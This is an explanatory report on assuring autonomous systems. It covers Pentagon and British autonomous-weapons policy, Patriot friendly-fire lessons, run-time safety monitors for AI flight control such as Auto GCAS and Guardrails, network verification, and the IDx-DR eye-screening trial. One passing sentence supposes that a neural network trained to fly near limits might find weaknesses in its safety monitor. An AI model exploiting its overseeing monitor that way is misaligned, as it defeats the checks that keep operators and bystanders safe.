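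The directive requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for instructions. The directive counts jamming, false signals and decoys as possible causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes, so a developer cannot excuse an attack on the wrong target by saying that the enemy deceived the weapon.

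The rules on later changes are stricter on paper than anything US regulators require of driverless taxis. Changes made after the first operational tests must be tested to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed too much for the old approval to cover them. Even if nobody modifies the weapon, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing.

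The directive requires developers to demonstrate that they can reprogram the weapon quickly, but also to retest what they change, which takes time. Automated tests can meet both requirements for minor updates, but they are less convincing for a learned component. The directive sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" difference, so a programme under pressure has some room to decide that its update is not substantial.

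### British policy and legal reviews

JSP 936, a November 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, covers AI across British defence, not just in weapons. It requires teams to assess ethical as well as safety risks throughout a system's life, and it makes named senior officers responsible for compliance. British policy also requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American wording.

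The two approaches leave different gaps. An AI program that recommends targets to an officer falls within JSP 936, but under the American definitions it is at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. An older missile battery that selects targets by fixed rules could be an autonomous weapon under the American definitions without counting as an AI system under the British policy. The 2003 accidents involved both kinds of risk, because software classified the target by rules and people accepted the classification.

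Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also obliges member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol and the United States has not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews anyway. For weapons that need senior approval, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

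Lawyers can judge a rifle largely from its design, because it fires where the soldier points it. With an autonomous weapon, they also have to ask whether it can tell a military target from a civilian one, which depends on its error rate in a particular place. The legal review is therefore only as reliable as the test data. A weapon that is lawful in an empty desert may be unlawful in a town, and retraining its software can mean that its lawfulness has to be reassessed. Article 36 lets each state choose its own review method and does not oblige states to publish their findings.

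### Why weapons are harder to test than cars

Topcu and colleagues treat attack as one of several obstacles to assurance. Autonomous weapons are meant for use against people who will try to defeat them, whereas a driverless taxi may never meet an attacker. The statistics that work for cars are therefore less reliable for weapons.

For an autonomous weapon, the worst weakness an enemy can find matters more than average performance over all conditions. Suppose a targeting system identifies vehicles correctly in all 3,000 varied trials. If battle resembled the trials, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the system makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000. But an enemy who discovers that a pattern of heated panels makes a lorry look like a tank will put the panels on as many lorries as possible. The error rate then depends on how often the enemy uses this trick, which the trials may never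 have included.

Testers can ask colleagues to play the enemy, and the directive in effect requires something similar. This finds many weaknesses, but only those the colleagues think of. A real enemy can also capture a weapon that failed to explode and study it at leisure.

Realistic trials are expensive, particularly when each one destroys the weapon. Twenty successful firings in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The US Air Force's X-62A, a test fighter that AI can fly, is reusable and carries a pilot who can take over, whereas an attack drone has no pilot on board and is destroyed when it crashes into its target. Simulation can supply more trials, but the people who build it have to guess how the enemy will behave.

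Secrecy limits who can check the results. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report. Central Command took 20 months to release its findings on Lieutenant White's death, and its summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile. The military has a good reason for some of this secrecy, because an enemy could exploit a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails. But nobody outside the armed forces can download data on a missile battery to test the military's conclusions, as they can with Waymo's crash data.

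Conditions also change faster than most test programmes can follow. If a trial takes six months and the enemy alters its jamming every six weeks, the jamming will have changed four times before the trial ends. Signe Redfield told the 2019 workshop that military systems change from time to time. The Pentagon now wants them to change continually, which would require continual retesting.

A weapon also does not always have a safe state to fall back on. A self-driving taxi that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually pull over, but a missile battery that holds fire may let a missile through. The directive says that reducing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Designers therefore have to balance two kinds of fatal error, firing at the wrong target and failing to fire at a real threat, and making one less likely often makes the other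 more likely.

### The Pentagon in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" but also calls for rigorous testing. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 version was apparently still in force in early December. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz say the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. Michael Horowitz had earlier led the Pentagon's revision of the directive.

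The update has revived an argument about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, but wants the Pentagon to update its definitions rather than replace them. The disagreement matters because the definition determines which weapons need senior review. If software proposes 100 targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous because the officer keeps control of the decision. The Patriot crews also kept control of the decision to fire. A definition based on formal control does not measure how much judgement a person exercised.

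In June, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to keep records of how they selected their targets. The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. But the committee largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

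The same draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive enemies. The director's office reviews major weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

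Directive 3000.09 gives several jobs only to this office, such as deciding when a modified weapon needs further operational tests. With fewer people, it will probably examine fewer changes just as the armed forces start making more. The services have their own test teams, and removing duplicate reviews might save time. But in the Patriot programme, the contractor, the army's developers and its testers all overlooked or played down the problems with human control, which is a strong argument for having someone outside the programme check the results.

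On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each service will also create a component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command still needs legislation. A memo of 30 November calls for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The memo's mission statement covers speed, scale and cost, but does not mention testing.

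### Slow approval or untested weapons

Supporters of faster approval point out that soldiers also die while a useful weapon is delayed. If a new drone interceptor would save ten soldiers a month, a six-month test would lead to 60 deaths that the interceptor could have prevented, so the test would be justified only if it prevented more than 60 deaths on average. Hegseth has ordered faster approval of weapons against drones, and a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) describes the military's approval processes for such weapons as historically lengthy.

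They add that combat shows how a real enemy will behave, which no test range can do. Hegseth said that Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". A slow test may even give false comfort, since it measures how the weapon performs against last year's jamming.

Patriot's record gives this side some support. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success, and none of the nine missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Patriot may have saved more people than it killed, and withholding it until it was free of errors would have been a poor decision.

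But the army could have used Patriot in the war and still made the fixes that might have saved the aircrews, including narrower criteria for identifying missiles, reliable IFF equipment, training on false alarms and safe routes home for friendly aircraft. It had about a decade to make them. The inquiries suggest that the army lost more by ignoring test results than it could have saved by skipping the tests.

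Patriot's history also shows that combat experience can mislead. According to Hawley, the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged its users to trust it without question. The war tested Patriot's ability to attack missiles but gave users little reason to worry about it firing on friendly aircraft. Combat provides evidence only about the situations that arise, and shots are recorded more reliably than near misses, so the statistics may omit a case in which a battery almost fired at an airliner.

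Civilians have the most to lose from untested weapons. The Tornado's air force had agreed on codes, routes and procedures with the Patriot crews, whereas a farmer's lorry has no transponder. Patriot's faults came to light because the victims were allied aircrew whose governments investigated. If a drone attacks the wrong lorry in enemy territory, its operators may never learn of the mistake, so they cannot rely on combat to reveal the drone's faults.

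Weapons also differ in how urgently they are needed and how much they endanger bystanders. An interceptor that destroys small drones above a base closed to other air traffic could reasonably enter service after short trials, with a rule that crews must switch it off when friendly aircraft approach. A drone that searches for vehicles to attack near a town needs far more evidence, and wartime use is a poor way to collect it. The directive's exemptions partly follow this logic, but they depend on the weapon's intended target rather than on who else is nearby. In 2003, for example, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but many aircraft were flying near its batteries.

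## AI flight control with a checked backup

Engineers can let a neural network fly an aircraft without first proving that the network is safe, provided that a simple, thoroughly checked program can always take over in time. The Patriot crews of 2003 had too little time and information to correct their machine. With a run-time monitor, a program makes the corrections instead of a crew. US Air Force fighters have carried such a monitor since 2014.

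*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same design can supervise a neural network instead of a human pilot, because the monitor's calculations do not depend on how the controller works.

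### How the monitor decides

The design separates performance from safety. A primary controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, flies almost all the time, and nobody has to prove that its commands are safe. A backup controller can perform only a few maneuvers, such as leveling the wings and climbing, but engineers have checked it thoroughly. A monitor determines which of the two is in control.

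The switch to the backup cannot wait until the aircraft reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A state therefore counts as safe only if the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from that point on. For a car with speed v and maximum braking a, the distance to the wall must be at least v²/(2a). At 100 miles per hour, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres.

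Aircraft rarely allow such a neat formula, so the computer usually simulates the backup instead. In every control cycle it repeats four steps:

1. Read the primary controller's command.
2. Predict where the aircraft would be a moment later if it followed that command.
3. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from that point.
4. Pass the command on if the simulated flight stays within every limit and ends in a condition that the aircraft can safely maintain. Otherwise, switch to the backup.

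The method works because every command the monitor allows leaves an escape route that the computer has already checked. If the next command would cut off that route, the monitor blocks it and the backup follows the route. This holds however badly the primary controller performs, as long as the aircraft starts in a safe state and the simulation matches its real motion. The route must also end safely, for example with a car stopping or an aeroplane circling at a safe height.

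In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. In 2001, Sha applied the design to aerospace and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second one, based on the older 747, keeps it within that design's limits.

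*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance. Instead, the computer checks each new escape route during operation and keeps the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. Checking during operation allows a more capable backup, but safety then depends on the simulation and on the program that checks the routes.

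### A pull-up in numbers

Suppose an aircraft is diving towards flat ground at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, with its wings level. The backup is a 5 g pull-up, as on the F-16. Gravity cancels about 1 g of that, leaving roughly 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. The aircraft follows an arc with a radius of v²/(g(n − 1)), where v is the speed, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and n is 5. The radius is about 1,020 metres.

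Before it levels out, the aircraft loses height equal to the radius multiplied by (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, so the pull-up must start at least that high. The height loss rises quickly with speed and dive angle. At 300 metres per second and 60 degrees, the aircraft loses about 1,150 metres in the same pull-up.

In the first dive, the aircraft descends 100 metres every second, so it loses 50 metres during a half-second delay. Rolling the wings level could easily take that long if the aircraft were banked. Errors in the sensors or in the computer's model of the aircraft add to the height lost.

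| Difference from the monitor's calculation | Extra height needed |
|---|---|
| The pull-up starts half a second late | 50 m |
| The aircraft is 30 m lower than measured | 30 m |
| The dive angle is 33 degrees, not 30 | 28 m |
| The speed is 210 metres per second, not 200 | 14 m |
| The aircraft achieves only 4 g | 46 m |

Starting the pull-up very early would cover all of these, but it would also interrupt pilots who had the dive under control. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study that measured how early is too early. Pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing and their anxiety. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

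In the example, the aircraft loses 150 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, so the pull-up can start at about 287 metres. If the first four differences in the table occurred together, the aircraft would need about 269 metres and would just miss the ground. If the pull-up were also weak, it would need about 329 metres and would crash. The designers therefore have to show that such errors will not coincide, improve the sensors, or accept some unnecessary pull-ups.

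### The record of Auto GCAS

The requirements for Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying. Auto GCAS will not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly.

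According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flights before it entered service. If every recovery worked, the 3/r formula gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about one in 530 for dives like those in the tests. So many tests were feasible because each took only minutes and testers could create the dangerous situation whenever they liked. They could not test every situation a neural network might get an aircraft into in the same way.

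Sources differ on how many lives the system has saved, probably in part because of their dates. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

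The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. A count of saves cannot confirm that figure without a count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The saves are still good evidence that the design works in service, particularly those in which the pilot was unconscious and would almost certainly have died otherwise.

### A standard for monitors

The standards body ASTM first published guidance on this design in 2017, as F3269, and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, was written mainly for uncrewed aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed ones. Its appendices include worked examples of a ground-collision avoidance system and a machine-learning autopilot.

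F3269 also includes an input manager, which checks sensor data for errors and inconsistencies before the monitor uses it. The other checked components are the monitor, the switch and one or more backups, called recovery functions.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who include an FAA software specialist and a Boeing engineer, explain two of its main requirements. Developers must list the conditions in which the unproven controller will operate and show that, in each one, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or exclude those conditions from the operating domain. The checked components must also meet the assurance level that the unproven controller would otherwise need. If an error in the controller could destroy the aircraft, the monitor needs the most rigorous development process.

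In return, developers need not produce the usual DO-178C evidence for the controller itself. They could, for example, buy it from a carmaker or use a product whose source code they cannot see. They can also update the controller after certification with little further approval, because the monitor's limits and the backup manoeuvre stay the same even though a retrained network may fly quite differently. This makes the approach one of the few practical answers to the barrier of change after approval.

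Hobbs and colleagues warn that even with a monitor, some confidence in the primary controller is still needed. Arithmetic supports them. Suppose a network without a monitor and backup would crash the aircraft once in 1,000 hours. To reduce that to once in a billion hours, the monitor and backup may fail only once in every million times the aircraft needs them. Even the strict end of level 4 in IEC 61508 allows ten times as many failures. If the network made a fatal mistake every hour, the monitor and backup could fail only once in a billion times.

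Even these figures hold only if the network and the monitor fail independently. A faulty altitude sensor could cause the network to put the aircraft into a dive and also prevent the monitor from detecting the dive.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The US Air Force has tested learned controllers in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that its Test Pilot School uses for experimental flight software. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the project to find out whether people could trust AI in air combat. In early December 2022, developers loaded AI software into the aircraft and flew it several times over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights by September 2023.

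The last of these tests were mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI but did not have to during the dogfights. At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a safety pilot would have had very little time to correct a late mistake.

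The aircraft also has automatic protection that confines experiments to a small part of what an F-16 can do (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*). If the experimental controller crosses one of the limits, a "safety trip" switches it off and restores normal F-16 handling. The margin outside those limits gives the safety pilot a chance to recover.

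The flights showed that a learned controller could fly a real fighter close to another aircraft with these protections in place, but not how often it would fail. Even 21 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent per flight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the project, so the flights did not all test the same version of the software.

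Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the results of the dogfights on national security grounds. Colonel James Valpiani, the head of the Test Pilot School, said at the time that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft under machine-learning control. The conditions were also easier than in war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among what the X-62A lacked.

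In September 2024, the same aircraft tested a more refined monitor called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, wanted to avoid the abrupt switch of the Simplex design, which can cut off a useful manoeuvre. Guardrails mixes the two sets of commands instead:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ equals e^(−βh), where h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the safe region and β sets how sharply the system reacts. This weight is close to zero far from the edge, where the pilot has full control, and rises to one at the edge, where the backup has full control.

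A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and tried to break the limits. In one scenario, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700. Guardrails kept the aircraft between the two heights and left the pilot partly in control throughout, although the aircraft bobbed up and down near the limits. Guardrails also turned the aircraft away from a forbidden area while the pilot was steering towards it.

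Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but the aircraft sometimes exceeded its acceleration limits by a fraction of a g. The mathematical guarantee applied only to a simplified model, in which the aircraft was a single point, there was no wind and the controls responded more simply than they really do. The excess did no harm in these tests, but near the ground the same kind of error would make the aircraft lose height, so the designers would need a larger margin.

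In these flights, Guardrails supervised a human pilot rather than a neural network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a similar monitor with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. A neural network may find weaknesses in the monitor that a test pilot would not think to look for, especially if its training rewarded flying close to the limits.

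### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers can sometimes prove that a network will never give certain wrong answers, which would reduce the need for a monitor. Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. This version used 45 small neural networks. Each took in inputs such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and scored five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

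Each network had 300 internal units and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. A unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. For any given combination of units that output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can easily check. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so the program had to eliminate huge groups of them at once.

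One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. A successful proof covers every possible input in that range, which no amount of test flying could do. The program also found inputs for which some networks violated other properties.

Researchers have since worked on far larger networks. In 2022, the annual competition for neural network verification programs included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But size is a poor measure of progress towards safety, because a typical proof about an image classifier shows only that tiny changes to one photograph cannot change the label the network gives it. The proof does not show that the label is correct or apply to any other photograph.

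The inputs explain much of the difference. Developers can define "far away and much slower" as a range of numbers, but they have no such definition for pictures of a pedestrian, so unclear requirements hinder proof just as they hinder testing. A proof also covers only one version of the network, so developers have to repeat it after retraining, while a monitor can stay the same.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, aimed to combine design-stage evidence with checks during operation. One of its test cases, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, was a low-cost underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable along the seabed. The vehicle has no GPS and limited sonar, and its designers can only partly predict how currents will move it.

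Researchers verified the networks that label the sonar images and some aspects of the complete control system. They also monitored the vehicle during its missions and calculated where it might end up given the uncertainty about its surroundings. These checks cover more than a proof about a network alone, because the vehicle can drift into an obstacle even if the network labels the image correctly. But the vehicle has to find obstacles with its sonar, whereas Auto GCAS can look up the terrain on a stored map.

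### Where a monitor falls short

Auto GCAS has an easier task than systems that guard against most other dangers, because the ground hardly moves, surveyors have mapped it, and climbing is nearly always the right response.

A monitor needs a backup action that is safe in every situation where the monitor might intervene. Pulling over seemed to meet this requirement for the Cruise taxi, but the taxi dragged a pedestrian while doing so. A missile battery may have no backup action that meets it.

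Several monitors can also trigger different actions at once. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. But climbing away from the ground may then take the aircraft across the boundary. A single system that handles both dangers can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes longer to build and costs more.

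Sensing is the other main weakness. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. If its navigation equipment failed, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Engineers therefore made it check its data and disable itself when a supporting system fails. This is sensible when a pilot is on board to keep flying the aircraft. If a neural network were flying alone, the same fault would leave it unsupervised, so an uncrewed aircraft needs duplicate sensors or a backup that works without the failed sensor.

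Many dangers are also hard to detect without a learned component. A monitor that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them. If it uses the same camera network as the main controller, both will miss the same person. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can provide a more independent check by detecting a solid object ahead without identifying it. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no such check. A rule against firing at friendly aircraft is easy to write, but a monitor would have needed a reliable way to identify those aircraft to enforce it.

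The monitor also has to keep running. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the programs share a computer and its operating system crashes, the backup may stop along with everything else.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against a monitor if a simple controller can do the job, or if a failure would do little harm. A monitor adds cost, parts that can break and openings for attackers. It makes most sense when the task requires a complex controller and engineers can describe the danger in a few measurable quantities.

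### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

F3269 limits the damage an unproven controller can do, but it helps little when no simple monitor exists, as with a network that recognises runways in camera images. Aviation then needs a way to judge how developers built and trained the network. The US-based standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on this in 2019. It began with SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why developers cannot rely on existing standards for machine learning.

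The committee's main product is a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) reports that a draft went out for public comment on 1 August 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

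The work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, will take longer. EUROCAE set a target of June 2027 for an analysis of what the standard lacks for this method. Many experimental autopilots learn this way, including the neural network in the simulated X-62A. A network trained on labelled examples to recognise images may therefore have a clear route to approval before an autopilot trained by reinforcement learning does.

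A standard helps a manufacturer only if regulators accept it as a way to meet their rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation. This would let the agency treat a cockpit assistant differently from a flight controller, although a company that makes both would have more rules to follow.

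*FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, June 2026) reported that the two agencies have also agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation. Aircraft makers usually need approval from both agencies. If they required different evidence about the same network, a manufacturer might have to train and test separate versions, and each version would have less flying experience.

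## Medical AI that decides without a clinician: eye screening and prescriptions

Aircraft monitors work because engineers can describe a danger such as hitting the ground with a few measurable quantities. Medical software rarely has such a safeguard. If a program misses an eye disease, no alarm goes off, and the patient may not notice for years. Developers therefore have to compare the program's decisions with better-informed ones, either before selling it or while patients are using it. IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, went through a formal trial before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, authorised it in 2018. Much of the evidence on Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions in Utah, is coming from its use with patients, and doctors are due to check less of its work as results come in.

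### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose some of their sight each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. The IDx-DR software lets an ordinary clinic check for the disease without a clinician having to interpret the images. A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease, or that the images are too poor to use.

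Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff ran the system after four hours of training. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that made it, but the developers froze the software before the trial and an outside laboratory supplied the diagnoses used to check its results.

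That laboratory, the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, had much better images than the software. Certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and added a scan that shows swelling. The graders counted patients as diseased if either eye reached level 35 on a standard severity scale or had swelling at the macula, the centre of the retina.

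The developers had set targets in advance for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. They had discussed both targets with the FDA.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

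The software detected 173 of 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The percentages in the table differ slightly from these raw counts because they come from a statistical model that adjusts for how the trial recruited participants. Specificity was clearly above its target, but sensitivity was only slightly above its target of 85 per cent. The interval for sensitivity extends below that target, so the software's long-run sensitivity could be a few points under it.

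These figures cover 819 of the 900 participants. Eight did not finish, 40 lacked a complete grading from the reading centre, and the software rejected the images of another 33. Under the extreme assumption that the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded patients, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent, which shows how much a modest amount of missing data can matter when the margin is narrow.

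The images were usable for 96.1 per cent of patients. Ten of the 33 who were rejected had the disease. A clinic that refers everyone with unusable images to a specialist would miss none of those ten, but would send 23 people for an examination they did not need. The analysis excluded 73 participants for missing gradings or poor images. Nearly half of them had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of those included, so the accuracy figures mostly describe people whose eyes are easy to photograph.

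No aircraft would fly with a part that failed one time in eight, but medicine can accept that rate here because the alternatives are worse. In three earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly detected 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same severity scale, and many patients see no specialist at all. Screening also happens every year, so a case missed once may be caught the next time. The chance of missing the same patient two years running would be less than 2 per cent if the software's mistakes were independent, but it is probably higher, since an eye that is hard to read one year is likely to be hard to read the next.

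### Why the result depends on the patients

A clinic needs to know how many people the software will miss and how many it will refer unnecessarily. Both numbers depend on how common the disease is among its patients. About 24 per cent of the participants in the trial analysis had it. A clinic whose patients mostly have recent, well-controlled diabetes might have a rate of 5 per cent. For every 1,000 patients with usable images, the trial's sensitivity and specificity give these results:

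| Per 1,000 patients | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases detected | 209 | 44 |
| Cases missed | 31 | 6 |
| False alarms | 71 | 88 |
| Chance that a referred patient has the disease | 75% | 33% |
| Chance that a cleared patient has the disease | 4.3% | 0.7% |

With the same software, three out of four referrals are correct in the first clinic but only one out of three in the second. The rest are false alarms. A false alarm takes up a specialist's time and causes some worry, but it seldom leads to needless treatment because the specialist examines the patient first. The second clinic's local eye doctors might still be unable to handle all the referrals.

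The trial's design partly determined its disease rate. To get enough patients with the disease, the researchers recruited 319 of those analysed from a group at higher risk, and 101 of them (32 per cent) had it. Among the other 500, 97 (19 per cent) did. Abràmoff and colleagues describe their sample as representative of Americans with diabetes in age, sex and ethnicity, but the disease rate in a clinic may differ from the trial's.

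Sensitivity can also vary with how advanced the patients' disease is. The software detected 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy threatened their sight, but only 136 of the other 160 patients with the disease, or 85 per cent. Its measured sensitivity would therefore be higher in a population with more advanced disease and slightly lower in one with mostly moderate disease. This is reassuring for patients, because the software is most reliable when a mistake would do the most harm.

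An almost identical version had achieved a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images. In the clinics, the share of cases it missed was about four times as large. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less experienced photographers, a less selective group of patients and the reading centre's better images, which showed disease that the laboratory's graders could not have seen. An assessor who had only the laboratory result would have greatly overestimated how well the system would perform in the clinics, and examining the software would not have revealed the problem.

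The test also covers only one disease. Six of 11 participants with a possible sign of glaucoma received a clear result, as did 13 of 26 with signs that can indicate age-related macular degeneration. IDx-DR was working as intended, because it was not designed to detect these conditions. But a patient with a clear result may skip the full eye examination that could have found them, so the clinic has to explain which conditions the test does not cover.

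### IDx-DR after authorisation

The FDA authorised the system for adults aged 22 and over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the system gives the result during the visit and sends it straight to the patient's electronic record. The company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, a figure that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats. The number of clinics does not measure how many patients they screen, how often the software is wrong, or whether the people it refers see a specialist.

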